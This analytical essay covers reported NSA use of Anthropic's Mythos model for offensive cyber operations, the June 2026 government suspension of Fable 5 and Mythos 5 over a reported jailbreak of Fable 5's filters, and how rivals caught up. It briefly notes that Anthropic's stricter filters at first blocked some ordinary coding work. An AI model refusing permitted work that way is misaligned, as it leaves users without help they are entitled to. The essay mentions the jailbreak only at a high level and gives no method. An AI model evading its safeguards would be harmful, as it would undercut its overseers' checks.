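In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model. Much of what the public knows about the agency's use comes from unnamed officials or second-hand accounts:

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | People who spoke to the Financial Times | The NSA neither confirmed nor denied it, and Anthropic did not comment |
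| The NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations | The same report | Unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether this includes live attacks |
| Mythos broke into almost all the NSA's classified systems within hours, in an authorised test | Senator Mark Warner, quoting the NSA's director | No agency has confirmed it |
| Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June | Defense One and the New York Times | Reported by two outlets, not officially confirmed |

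TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which summarises the Financial Times story, reports that one person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. That describes what the model could do, not necessarily what the NSA has done with it. Another source, close to Anthropic, argued that the United States needs offensive tools to strengthen its defence because its adversaries could build similar ones, according to Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA*.

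The story about the NSA's own systems reached the public indirectly, through The Economist, and appears in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version, that the model found flaws in highly secure government networks within hours. Finding flaws in some networks is much easier than breaking into almost all of them. Even the stronger version would not show that the agency could do the same to China, where it would lack permission, know less about the networks, and face defenders trying to remove it.

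The two uses of Mythos also conflict. Once Glasswing's partners repair a flaw, the NSA can no longer use it, and an agency that knows repairs are coming has a reason to use its secret flaws sooner, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model. Any flaw the NSA keeps secret also remains open in American software. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly explained how it decides which flaws to report.

### How the US government interrupted its own access

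The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons started before Mythos was public, during negotiations over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic sued, calling the measures illegal retaliation.

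The courts disagreed for months before the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. A judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the label in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's ban stand in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the ban did not apply to the supply of Mythos to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Pentagon was therefore arguing that Anthropic threatened national security while one of its agencies reportedly relied on the company for hacking.

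A second conflict began on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover its other models, which should have left Mythos Preview available to anyone who still used it.

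The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and also a competitor, had reported the problem to the Commerce Department. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models had similar weaknesses, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed that the jailbreak did not justify such a strong reaction. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said he could not see how anyone could call a jailbreak of a cyber weapon minor.

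TechSpot suggests another motive, that officials used the order to get cooperation they could not require under a voluntary scheme. On 2 June, Trump had asked AI companies to give the government voluntary access to new models 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later without briefing the government first. The terms on which officials lifted the order fit this explanation, but they would also make sense if the jailbreak were the only concern.

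The order affected Americans as well as foreigners. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that some of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5. The agency was then using the model to find software flaws, according to a New York Times story relayed by L'AntiDiplomatico's *La NSA perde l'accesso a uno strumento chiave di IA*.

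In late June, the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that Anthropic promised to let the government examine new models before release. Anthropic also installed stricter filters, which at first blocked some ordinary coding work.

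The 19-day interruption used up about a tenth of the lead over open-weight models in cybersecurity, which Epoch AI thinks is six to seven months. In return, the government gained an earlier look at Anthropic's future models. This may last much longer than any one model's lead, but it gives the government an advantage over an American company rather than a foreign rival.

### What rivals did in the meantime

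Rivals caught up faster than maintainers could fix the flaws Anthropic had reported. OpenAI was close behind from the start, and two months after Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached a similar kind of ability, maintainers had still not fixed most of the flaws.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The company removed material about cyber attacks from the model's training data to make misuse harder, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

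The decision still made sense for an open-weight model. Anthropic could add filters to Fable 5 after a jailbreak, or switch it off, but Moonshot cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. However, the lower score is weak evidence of what the Chinese government can use. Moonshot presumably knows how to train the stronger version and could make one for an undisclosed customer. Olivia Shen, a security expert at the University of Sydney, similarly said of June's events that states may have equally advanced models that outsiders have not seen.

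There is little public evidence so far that attackers have used the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks using only two. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but flaws are usually published only once a patch exists, so the count omits most of those that don't have one yet. VulnCheck also wouldn't know if a spy agency had used a flaw undetected.

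### Which gains will last

Repairs to software flaws remain useful after rivals catch up. One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker create a fake bank website that looked completely genuine. Once a device's owner has installed the repair, a better Chinese model cannot reopen that flaw on the device. The people the repair protects do not need access to Mythos. By the definition of consolidation, Anthropic and its partners turned part of their lead into a lasting gain, although programmers will keep writing code with new flaws.

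For open-source software, the effort largely stalled after the first success. Anthropic decided quickly and gave its partners the model within weeks, but it had not arranged for enough people to follow up on what the model found. The resulting collection of unrepaired flaws could become a liability. Nick Reese of New York University told IT Brew in *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that foreign states would want to steal such a collection.

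Nobody outside the government can judge whether the NSA consolidated its advantage. A spy agency can benefit from a break-in even after the victim fixes the vulnerability, because it keeps the documents it copied. The NSA may have spent the spring of 2026 reading a great deal of Chinese and Iranian military correspondence, or it may have spent those months on tests and lost part of its access before it could begin such operations. It would decline to comment in either case. The public evidence can show only that the interruption in June made the agency's work harder.

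Some people outside Anthropic thought restraint was the right choice. The software developer Willison (2026) supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests security by staging attacks, told IT Brew that it was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers got a model as good. The case for restraint is strong when a lead will last only months and both sides depend on much of the same software. Most of the gains from a campaign of attacks would have ended with the next repairs, and the attacks would have invited retaliation while American networks still had many security flaws.

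Anthropic showed restraint in public, but if the Financial Times is right, it was also helping the NSA to attack, so we cannot tell from 2026 what a purely defensive use of the lead would have achieved. Defenders also did not get everything they needed. At the launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its $35 million fund in August also consisted of credits. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but maintainers mostly lacked the time to check the findings and drafts.
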